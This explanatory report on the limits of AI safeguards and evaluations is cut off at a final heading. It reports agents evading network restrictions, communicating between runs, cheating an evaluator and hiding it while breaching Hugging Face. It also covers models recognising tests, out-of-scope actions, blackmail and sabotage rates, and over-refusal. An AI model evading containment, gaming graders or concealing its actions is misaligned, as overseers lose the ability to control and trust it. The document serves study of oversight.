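Researchers developed new tools in 2025 for marking and tracing AI-generated content, but companies used them inconsistently. Fairly simple changes to a file can remove or degrade a watermark, and people can also forge one. The same is true of metadata, the information stored with a file about how it was made.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person made an image, because the image may have come from a generator that adds no mark, or editing may have destroyed the mark. A detected watermark is stronger evidence that the image is AI-generated, but it is not proof, because watermarks can be forged.

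Other detectors look for signs of AI in content without a watermark. They have limited success, and their performance differs between text, images and other media. A researcher estimating how much AI-generated material is spreading online can allow for a known error rate, but a teacher deciding whether a student cheated can't use that average to determine whether the detector is wrong about the student's essay.

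### Open-weight models

People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out the filters and monitoring. They can also remove safeguards inside the model more easily, because refusal training adjusts the model's parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. Many users have neither the skill nor any reason to do so. The danger comes from the minority who have both, and from people who use their altered copies. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues.

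Releasing a model for download is irreversible because nobody can recall every copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders casual users, but other people may have stored it or posted it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody switch to it. Products that firms have built on the model also inherit its flaws.

Durability matters much more for a released model than for a hosted one, because a company can repair a hosted safeguard after somebody finds a weakness. The safeguards in a released model have to withstand methods that attackers may invent years later, when computing power will probably be cheaper.

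Filtering dangerous material out of training data is a promising defense against tampering because the model may never learn the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker would have to supply it as well as undo any refusal. Developers are also trying training methods to resist tampering. OpenAI used some of these techniques in its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and reported that even versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But other studies have shown that retraining can disable safeguards, and researchers still have no reliable way to measure how much tampering a model will withstand.

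Open weights also have safety benefits, since many more researchers can examine the model and find its faults. Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends largely on what the model can do. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap arises partly because people use models in situations that testers did not try, as when companies began using chat-trained Claude models as agents. Rates of misbehaviour also changed when Kutasov and colleagues altered a small detail of a fictional scenario, the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude.

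A developer can widen this gap by training on cases that resemble the test, which improves the test score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general, and they compare it to fixing a symptom.

Models can also distinguish between test settings and real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. A good test result therefore provides less assurance, because the model may behave well everywhere or only when the situation looks like a test. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training may have taught the model to be careful when it sees certain cues.

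If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate in similar situations is below about 0.3%. If the model recognised 900 of those tests and behaved differently as a result, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 3%. In practice, testers do not know exactly which tests the model recognised, so the failure rate is even harder to estimate.

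This problem has already caused a disagreement between a developer and a government tester. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the evaluation. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if it came from recognising the evaluation.

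One possible response is to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating its situation as a test. Anthropic began using this method in 2025 to study its models' situational awareness, but the approach is still uncommon. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

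### From test results to harm in real use

The harm from misuse depends on how many people try, how often they get past the safeguards and how often the model's help then leads to damage. Attack tests measure only how often people get past the safeguards, usually with skilled attackers who are trying hard, so even an accurate failure rate does not measure harm. If half of determined attackers succeed, the consequences will be very different with ten such attackers a year than with ten thousand.

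The same caution applies to Claude Sonnet 4's 22% rate of misbehaviour, which researchers measured using dilemmas built to tempt the model. The rate does not show how often agents running on the model blackmail people or sabotage research in ordinary work, because nobody knows how often similar dilemmas occur there. Cutting the rate to 1% could therefore prevent many incidents or very few.

Data from real use could help answer these questions, but little exists. Bengio and colleagues point to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, and to wide differences in how much developers disclose about their safeguards. New models also arrive so quickly that researchers have little time to collect systematic data on the old ones.

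Measuring how much harm a filter prevents would be difficult even with better reporting. A company would have to compare similar groups of users with and without the filter, which would mean deliberately exposing people to the danger. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic cannot serve as that comparison, because people doing paid feedback work are not typical of the public. A long period without a rare catastrophe may show only that nobody with the necessary skill has tried to cause one.

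### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Because direct evidence is limited, companies also argue for the safety of their systems by combining test results with reasoning about what the models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a long argument of this kind about the risk from misaligned models.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears across many situations and has escaped its notice. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. The company therefore relies heavily on the misalignment being absent. It lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

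METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

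METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

METR agreed because of limited capabilities, a reassurance that weakens as models become more capable unless safeguards improve enough to replace it. METR had also cited limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as very low in February 2026, but by August it had raised its estimate to low.

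## Which limits would remain however good the engineering became?

The failure rates measured so far are for particular models and filters, and better engineering could lower most of them. A government deciding whether to rely on safeguards in the long run also needs to know which errors even the best engineering could not remove. Mathematical proofs answer part of that question, though a smaller part than the term "impossibility proof" might suggest.

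### The guardrail theorem

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) presents a theorem on when a guardrail could be perfect. The theorem is about simplified versions of a model, a rule and a filter.

The theorem treats the model as a generator, a program that takes a prompt and a seed and always finishes with a finite string of symbols. The seed fixes the model's random choices. The theorem assumes that the generator is "full", meaning that every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and seed. A policy is the set of strings that the model must not output. A guard is a program that examines the prompt and the output and always finishes with a verdict of block or pass.

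An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. It must do both, because a guard could meet the first condition by blocking everything or the second by passing everything, and it would be useless either way. The theorem states that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any string, always finish, and correctly report whether the policy forbids it.

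An algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as an exact guard. To prove the converse, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a certain string is forbidden. The guard only has to be right about outputs that the model could give to the prompt it is shown, so they first need a prompt that can produce the string. They run the generator on one combination of prompt and seed after another until the string appears, which it always does eventually because the generator is full. They then give the guard that prompt and the string, and its verdict is the answer. This procedure works for every string, so it is an algorithm that decides the policy. An exact guard therefore cannot exist if no algorithm decides the policy.

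Any guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only 500, an engineer could attach a list of those 500 strings with the correct verdicts, and the patched guard would make no mistakes, which is impossible if the policy is undecidable. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. This is still true if the guard is a language model, because a language model is a program.

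### Banning a phrase and banning an effect

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, because software can check any output for the phrases. An exact guard therefore exists, but it will pass a nerve agent recipe that avoids the listed phrases, since the policy does not forbid it.

A policy might forbid any program that would delete a user's files when run. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Any program can be turned into a new one that first runs the original in isolation and then deletes the files. The new program deletes files only if the original stops. A guard that could always tell whether a program would delete files could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

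The argument applies to much more than deleting files. Any policy that judges programs purely by what they do, and that permits some and forbids others, is undecidable. This is a version of Rice's theorem, a standard result from 1953. Amer and colleagues also use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that no algorithm can enforce a ban on exactly the false statements of arithmetic.

They apply the same reasoning to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They say this is not a theorem about persuasion, and it does not prove that no filter could recognise all manipulative text.

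### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem does not rule out a perfect guard for real chatbots, because their replies have a maximum length and so they are not full generators. A length limit leaves finitely many possible outputs, and a table with the right verdict for each one would be an exact guard. However, nobody could build a table that large, and no general method can produce the right table from the length limit alone.

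The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. A guard's infinitely many mistakes might all involve strings so long or strange that no user ever encounters them. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use and any target error rate above zero, some guard lets no forbidden output through and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than the target. It passes the permitted strings within a finite collection that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. The proof does not provide a way to find this guard, but it does mean that the theorem is not evidence that filters don't work.

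A guard's low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is choosing prompts to beat it. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time, and each success causes at least $10 million in damage. The expected loss is then at least $10 per use, even if the guard almost never errs with other users.

Exact enforcement is more realistic for actions than for text. Suppose engineers list the actions that an AI agent must never take, and a monitor checks every action against the list before it happens and can block it. The monitor can be exact because it doesn't have to predict what a program will eventually do, even though no guard could identify every harmful program by reading the code.

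McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues for building agents whose code can only request an action, with a single checkpoint deciding whether to perform it. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, gives the example of an agent that can use email, databases and a web browser, but whose filter checks only the email. The agent can copy confidential data into a web address and send it out through the browser. A checkpoint covering every tool would receive that request, but if the agent is allowed to browse, the checkpoint still has to recognise that the address contains confidential data. Amer and colleagues similarly find that the original problem returns when the harm lies in the content an action delivers, because a monitor then has to judge that content.

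This distinction matters when drafting rules. A law could reasonably require that an agent never make a payment without approval, provided that every payment goes through a point where software can stop it. But if a law required that a model never produce harmful text, inspecting the text could not guarantee compliance in general. For rules of that kind, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, and the conditions of use and type of attacker it applies to.

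### Layers that fail together

If no single filter is perfect, a company can use several, an approach called defence in depth. This can greatly reduce the share of attacks that get through if the layers' misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely to get past the others. In a hypothetical case where each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, all three together would miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

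Now suppose that 10% of each layer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a language that none of the three handles well. These shared misses make up 1% of all attacks (0.1 × 0.1) and get past every layer. Each layer also misses 9% of attacks for reasons of its own, and all three miss the same attack this way about 0.07% of the time (0.09³). In total, about 1.07% of attacks get through, roughly ten times the rate for independent layers.

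A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook for risk analysts describes this way of dividing up failures, which is called the beta factor model. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once. The nuclear industry now generally uses more detailed models, but the handbook describes this one as useful when data on shared failures are scarce, as they are for AI. The handbook also gives an example of varied equipment with a shared weakness. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Their different power sources did not help, because the fault was in a part that both kinds had.

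Adding more layers with the same weakness helps very little. In the example, a fourth layer would reduce the total only from 1.07% to 1.01%, and no number of extra layers would bring it below 1%. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same argument about safeguards for generative AI, and warns that layers can fail together if they share training data, underlying models, policy categories or infrastructure. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if they always failed together.

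Attackers can also try more than once. If the layers miss 0.1% of attacks and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a miss rate of 1.07%, about 93 attempts give the same chance.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The same prompt may fail every time it is sent, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer tries. The calculation still suggests that a company should limit attempts as well as improve its filters. If it closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker needs 200 accounts to make 1,000 attempts.

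How much real safeguards overlap is an empirical question. In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many failures would affect several techniques, though with notable variation. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked.

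| Layers tested by Yang | Miss rate of each layer alone | Expected joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules were 174 patterns that software matched against the text of each action, and the judges were language models. The rules and a judge missed actions almost independently of each other, but the two judges tended to miss the same ones. This was partly because some actions were hard to judge, though Yang could not establish how much of the overlap that explained.

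Improving one layer's score did not always improve the whole system. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth. But the extra rules stopped nothing new once three AI judges were in place. A company that chose filters by their individual scores could pay for an improvement that left its overall protection unchanged.

These results come from a fixed set of actions, with nobody adapting to the safeguards. Yang notes that someone who knows the rules could word a harmful action to avoid every pattern. Even without an attacker, in a subject area they weren't designed for, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked.

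Engineers can reduce shared failures by combining different kinds of safeguard. Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails in the same ways as the rest. But engineers can only find the shared weaknesses that they think to test for or that happen to appear in their tests. They may make the remaining risk very small without being able to prove how small it is.

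### The same request from different people

In the guardrail theorem, a policy is a list of forbidden outputs, but sometimes the output alone does not determine whether harm will follow. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to explain "key weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies". A health official could use the answer to strengthen the response to an outbreak, while someone planning an attack could use it to evade that response.

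If the official and the attacker type the same words and the filter has no other information, it must treat them the same way, either refusing the official or helping the attacker. A more intelligent filter would have the same problem, because its input would still lack the fact that distinguishes them. This limit doesn't depend on the mathematics of infinite strings, so it applies even to a single short question.

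Cybersecurity defenders have to study attackers' methods, so safeguards often can't distinguish their requests from an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms. A student who has found an intruder's foothold in a network may need to ask how it works, and an attacker might ask the same question.

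Better engineering can still prevent many wrongful refusals. When Anthropic released its Fable model in June, security researchers complained that its safeguards blocked even code review and help with reading a blog post, according to cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026). A filter that interpreted those requests correctly could have let them through with little risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found a similar problem in biology. Refusals depended on how a request was worded, so a safeguard could reject routine work that contained an alarming term and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file.

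Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. We cannot tell from that percentage alone how much the filter improved. Blocks can fall because a filter distinguishes better between safe and dangerous requests, which can reduce both wrongful refusals and missed harm, or because the same filter is set to be more lenient, which reduces wrongful refusals but lets more harm through.

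A company can also give the system more information about the user. Anthropic and OpenAI both vet security professionals and give those who pass access with fewer restrictions. If the health official has passed such a check, the system can treat them differently from an anonymous user. But somebody must decide what evidence is good enough, and an approved user may still lie about their purpose. The checks can also favour established organisations. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that access to unfiltered models remains limited to large corporations, even though researchers have argued for giving vetted scientists access.

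### Blocking too much or too little

When a safeguard cannot tell legitimate users from dangerous ones, somebody has to choose which mistakes to accept. If 10,000 people ask the question about biothreat response and ten of them intend harm, refusing everyone turns away 9,990 legitimate users, while answering everyone helps the ten. If the sole aim is to minimise total harm, refusing is better only when helping one malicious user does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate user.

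Researchers can inform that comparison by studying how much the answer would add to an attacker's abilities and whether a health official could easily find the same information elsewhere. But their measurements cannot determine how to weigh a delayed research project against a small chance of mass death. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers developers a more orderly way to make such choices, based on how much a request would contribute to an attack, the risk involved, the benefit to defenders, how often legitimate users would make the request, and its technical complexity. This makes the reasons for a refusal easier to inspect, but developers still have to decide how much benefit justifies a given risk.

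Refusing more requests is not automatically safer. Amer and colleagues point out that a research tool might withhold an idea needed to find a remedy, or a security tool might exclude an unfamiliar method needed to recognise a vulnerability. Both examples are hypothetical, but a company that counts only the dangerous answers its filter prevents will miss any harm caused by withholding useful ones.

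### A developer's decision or a public one?

None of these limits proves that a government must make the choice. A developer knows its own model and can see which requests its filters block. It can also change course quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable within about two months. For some safeguards, the developer's judgement is enough. If a writing assistant refuses to produce swear words, the refusal mostly affects its customers, and those who object can use another product.

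The case is different when the harm falls on people outside that relationship. The victims of a biological attack might never have used the model or had any say in how its developer set the filter. The developer hears from scientists whose work the filter blocks, but not from people who might suffer in a future attack, so it could make the filter too lenient. It could also make the filter too strict if it fears blame for a disaster more than it values the blocked research. Patients whom that research might have helped will never know about it, so they have little influence on the decision either.

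*BioSecBench-Refusal* found that refusal rates varied greatly between providers, and it describes acceptable risk as "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms". If several models are equally capable, an attacker can choose the most permissive one, so the stricter companies' extra refusals burden their legitimate users without stopping the attacker. One developer cannot solve this by adjusting how often its own model refuses. The companies need a common minimum standard for the most serious harms, whether they agree on it themselves or a government imposes it.

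For a few severe harms, a public rule could set the highest acceptable miss rate against a specified kind of attacker and require companies to measure wrongful refusals as well. It need not set every filter's threshold, and could leave the engineering to the companies. Who should have the standing to choose that level of risk is a separate political question. Amer and colleagues add that whoever oversees a safeguard needs enough information, time and authority to change the policy or suspend the system. A developer can set up such oversight internally, which may be enough for a writing assistant. But a virologist whom every major provider has wrongly refused needs someone outside those companies with the power to review the decisions.

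## Is safety a property of the model or of the setting it is used in?

A filter that cannot distinguish a health official from an attacker is missing information about the setting, and no change to the model will supply it. Some engineers think most of AI safety is like this. They argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing who will use it, for what purpose, and who or what will catch its mistakes. Others reply that a model can be dangerous in itself, especially if it acts on goals that nobody gave it.

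If safety is a property of the model, the developer can build it in once for every customer, but if it is a property of the setting, hospitals, employers and regulators have work to do that no developer can do for them.

### System safety

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued that safety is a property of the setting in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, his response to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. He goes further than Casper, who doubted that aligned models would be enough for safety, and doubts that a model can be called "safe" at all.

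Dobbe draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with accidents involving software for decades, and especially on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. System safety means finding hazards and eliminating or controlling them through analysis, design and management. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to an accident, such as two aircraft flying too close together. An engineer could not find this hazard by examining only one of the aircraft. Preventing it takes radar, radios, trained controllers and rules about who gives way.

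Leveson's version of the discipline covers managers' interests, the licensing of critical staff, and the effect of the law on accident investigations, since people who fear a lawsuit may not report what went wrong. Dobbe complains that the International AI Safety Report has a much narrower scope. The report defines a system as the model and other software, such as the interface and filters, but leaves out the user. It defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. An analyst who adopts these definitions may never consider training staff, changing a work procedure or banning a use, because these are outside the "system".

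### Reliability is a different thing

Dobbe's main criticism is that AI researchers mistake reliability for safety. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified. Engineers can measure reliability by testing the component alone, but Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

Facial recognition illustrates why technical performance is not sufficient for safety. As a system gets better at recognising faces, it may also help people with malicious intent to single out and marginalise particular groups, even when it has no technical fault.

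Facial recognition is a case of misuse, but accidents can happen in the same way. Suppose a hospital's model writes accurate summaries of patients' records and puts allergies last, and the ward's software shows only the first five lines. A nurse reads the screen and gives a patient a drug listed as an allergy on the sixth line. Both components worked as intended, so a test of either one alone would have found no fault.

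Dobbe uses weather prediction in aviation as an example of safety without high reliability. AI forecasts are sometimes wrong, but this is usually acceptable because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

Reliability still matters. Suppose a forecast misses dangerous weather on 5% of flights, and the crew fails to notice in one of every 1,000 such cases. One flight in 20,000 then runs into danger without warning, and halving the forecaster's error rate would help as much as halving the crew's. But the two rates may be connected. If a better model errs on only 1% of flights, and crews come to trust it so much that they overlook one error in 100, one flight in 10,000 runs into danger without warning. A developer who tested only the forecasts would report a fivefold drop in errors, even though the risk had doubled. These invented figures illustrate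 Leveson's warning that reliability and safety can conflict.

### The curse of flexibility

Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so people keep adding functions to it. When something goes wrong, they tend to add another layer of software instead of redesigning the whole. Commercial pressure encourages this because a patch is quicker. Leveson calls the result the curse of flexibility. The limit on a software design is how much people can understand, and the worst problems come when nobody knows what the software should or shouldn't do.

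Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. Its developers cannot fully explain how a large model works, and they build it before anyone has decided what it will be used for. In system safety, engineers start from the accident they want to prevent and work down to what each component must do. For example, a hospital that wants to prevent overdoses can work out how many errors it can tolerate from its dosing software, given how many its pharmacists catch. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this calculation, because the same model will also write advertisements and fix payroll software, and some of its uses don't exist yet.

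Dobbe regards refusal training and content filters as late patches. He accepts that they may make a model more reliable, but says they alone cannot justify a claim of safety. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that for many safety-critical jobs the logical choice is a simpler model or no general-purpose AI.

His argument supports a narrower claim than the slogan. It gives good grounds for refusing to certify a general-purpose model as safe for everything, but it does not show that every use is unsafe. His own aviation example suggests otherwise, since a safe system can include an imperfect and poorly understood component if other parts catch its errors. A general-purpose model that drafts letters for a careful clerk might be safe in the same way.

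Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, also prefer simpler tools, and they use policing to show what a buyer gives up by choosing a general one. A face-matching tool either names the right person or does not, so its maker can count the errors and compare them between ethnic groups. There is no such standard for a model that summarises a witness statement, because every sentence in the summary can be true and the summary can still mislead by leaving something out.

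Narrow tools were expensive to build, but the work also made their safety easier to assess, even if nobody did it for that reason. Developers had to define the task, collect examples of correct answers and measure the tool's mistakes. A police force can now create a new application by writing a prompt, without doing this work. Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is adequate evidence.

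However, they attribute much of the trouble to the model. They say that open-ended output, learned bias and fluent but unreliable explanations are dispositions of the model that carry over into every product built on it, including products that look purpose-built. A police force could therefore study its own setting carefully and still adopt a model with a problem that the force did not create and cannot fix.

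### When the model lacks the context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reached a conclusion close to Dobbe's by considering misuse. A phishing email might tell its victim that a project is due and ask them to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails at all.

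Narayanan and Kapoor's disinformation example is less obvious. If a developer trained a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. In one study they cite, true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. So a model that never wrote anything false could still help with the more damaging kind of campaign.

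For these reasons they want most defences against misuse placed where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think it is much easier to spot an abusive account than an abusive request, since an investigator can review hundreds of requests together and sometimes the attack that followed.

They made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They first included sexual images made without consent, then withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. But they still thought it reasonable for a developer to block all nudity. This suggests that building a refusal into the model makes sense when few customers need anything in the blocked category. Nude images meet that test, but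 email does not, because nearly all customers need it.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had stopped short of a blanket statement. They wrote mainly about misuse, said that their argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures, and denied that aligning models was useless. They and O'Keefe disagree mostly about how often safety is a property of the model.

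One of their factual premises has become dated. In 2024 they could say that a would-be bioterrorist's questions were mostly general biology and that the information was already on the internet. By 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would give such a person meaningful help, so a refusal could matter even when the model could not identify who was asking.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses Hurricane Katrina to extend the argument from misuse to harm in general. After the levees broke in New Orleans, the authorities built a flood control system that cost $14.5 billion. The essay argues that the nearly 1,400 deaths were also partly due to weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which a better levee would not repair. This is a fair warning against fixing only the part that visibly failed, but better public services would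 not have held back the water. An analysis of the whole system may still find that one component deserves most of the money.

### Safe use of AI, or safe AI

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes what engineers do when they cannot trust a component. It places AI systems on a scale by how much of each system is AI.

AI systems vary in how much conventional engineering surrounds the model. A self-driving car is near the high end, and its designers can treat the AI as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards that check its behaviour while the car is running. A language model with a prompt and permission to act on a computer is at the low end. It has little around it to check its behaviour, and nobody can specify in advance what correct research or correspondence looks like.

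As AI makes up more of a system, designers tend to give up on "safe use of AI" and try to build "safe AI" by making the model trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong approach. They consider aligning opaque models intractable and want engineers to concentrate on external monitors, diverse components, partitions between parts of the system, and designs that fail safely.

They acknowledge that when AI does most of the work, the checker will often have to be AI as well. Yang found that two AI judges tended to miss the same harmful actions, which shows how much protection can be lost this way. For some tasks, conventional software can check an answer it could not have produced, such as by confirming that a timetable has no clashes. But no program can confirm that a strategy memo is sound, so the advice to use AI safely is hardest to follow for the jobs that companies are now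 giving to agents.

### An agent with goals of its own

The arguments so far treat the model as a tool that somebody misuses or a component that sometimes errs. An agent that pursues a goal its developer never intended might also look for weaknesses such as gaps in the crew's training, which a faulty forecast does not do. It would carry that goal into every setting where it was installed. Ten thousand offices running the same model would share this danger even if their staff and procedures differed.

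Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body. In the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he named three conditions that, as researchers have long warned, could combine to cause a loss of control. The agent has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

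Bengio's list covers both the model and its setting. The goal and the capability are properties of the agent, while whoever runs the agent controls the environment. If a disaster requires all three, removing any one will prevent it, so a developer who cannot be sure of the agent's goal can still work on its environment.

But the conditions are not independent, because what an environment "allows" depends on the agent inside it. A sandbox that contains one model may fail to contain a more capable successor, even if the sandbox has not changed. A laboratory that approved its containment last year therefore has to examine it again when the model changes. Safety in this case is a relation between the agent and its setting, so a certificate for either one alone would soon be out of date.

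System safety has tools for describing such a relation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's methods to loss of control. An analyst draws the organisation as a set of controllers, each giving commands to the level below and receiving feedback from it. For every command, the analyst considers what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped applying it too soon.

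For example, the staff who can halt a test rely on logs and monitors to know when they should. If an agent hides what it is doing, they receive false feedback and may never halt the test, even though the off switch works. The method can therefore account for an agent that conceals things, provided the analyst considers that possibility. The forum post *Engineering a Safer World*, which also applies Leveson's approach, describes loss of control more as a process than as a single moment. On that view, an organisation may have many chances to step in before control is gone, and it can miss one after another.

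### The breach of Hugging Face

According to the panel, all three of Bengio's conditions were present together in the summer of 2026. On 16 July the hosting site Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing on their ability to exploit vulnerable software. The immediate consequences were limited, though Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

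On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an advance unedited version of its brief on the case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which draws on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports a scale of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

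The panel's immediate lesson concerns the setting, where it found that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. Its more serious concern is that current training can give agents goals that nobody chose, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and then hide it. One way this can happen is reward hacking, in which a model rewarded for high scores during training may learn to get them without doing the task. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

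OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident moved from the setting towards the model. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

If OpenAI had contained the agents properly, the same models with the same tendencies would not have reached Hugging Face. Even the weak containment would probably have done no harm if the models had failed a hard task honestly. Since removing either cause would have prevented the breach, the breach alone cannot show which of them matters more.

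We could learn more from a pattern across many incidents, but the known cases are a biased sample. The public learns of a breach when containment has failed, so a list of breaches will always make containment look weak, and we can infer little from it about how often agents behave badly inside a sandbox that holds. The cases also come largely from tests of hacking ability, where developers set hard targets for agents they have trained to persist, so they are poor evidence of how the same models would behave in an accounts department.

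The best evidence for looking inside the model is that the agents worked against the safeguards around them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend partitions and monitoring, but these agents communicated across partitions and tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator. A faulty pump does not evade its safeguards in this way. The assumption that layers of defence will fail for unrelated reasons is badly wrong for an agent that works against several of them at once.

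### Whose failure was it?

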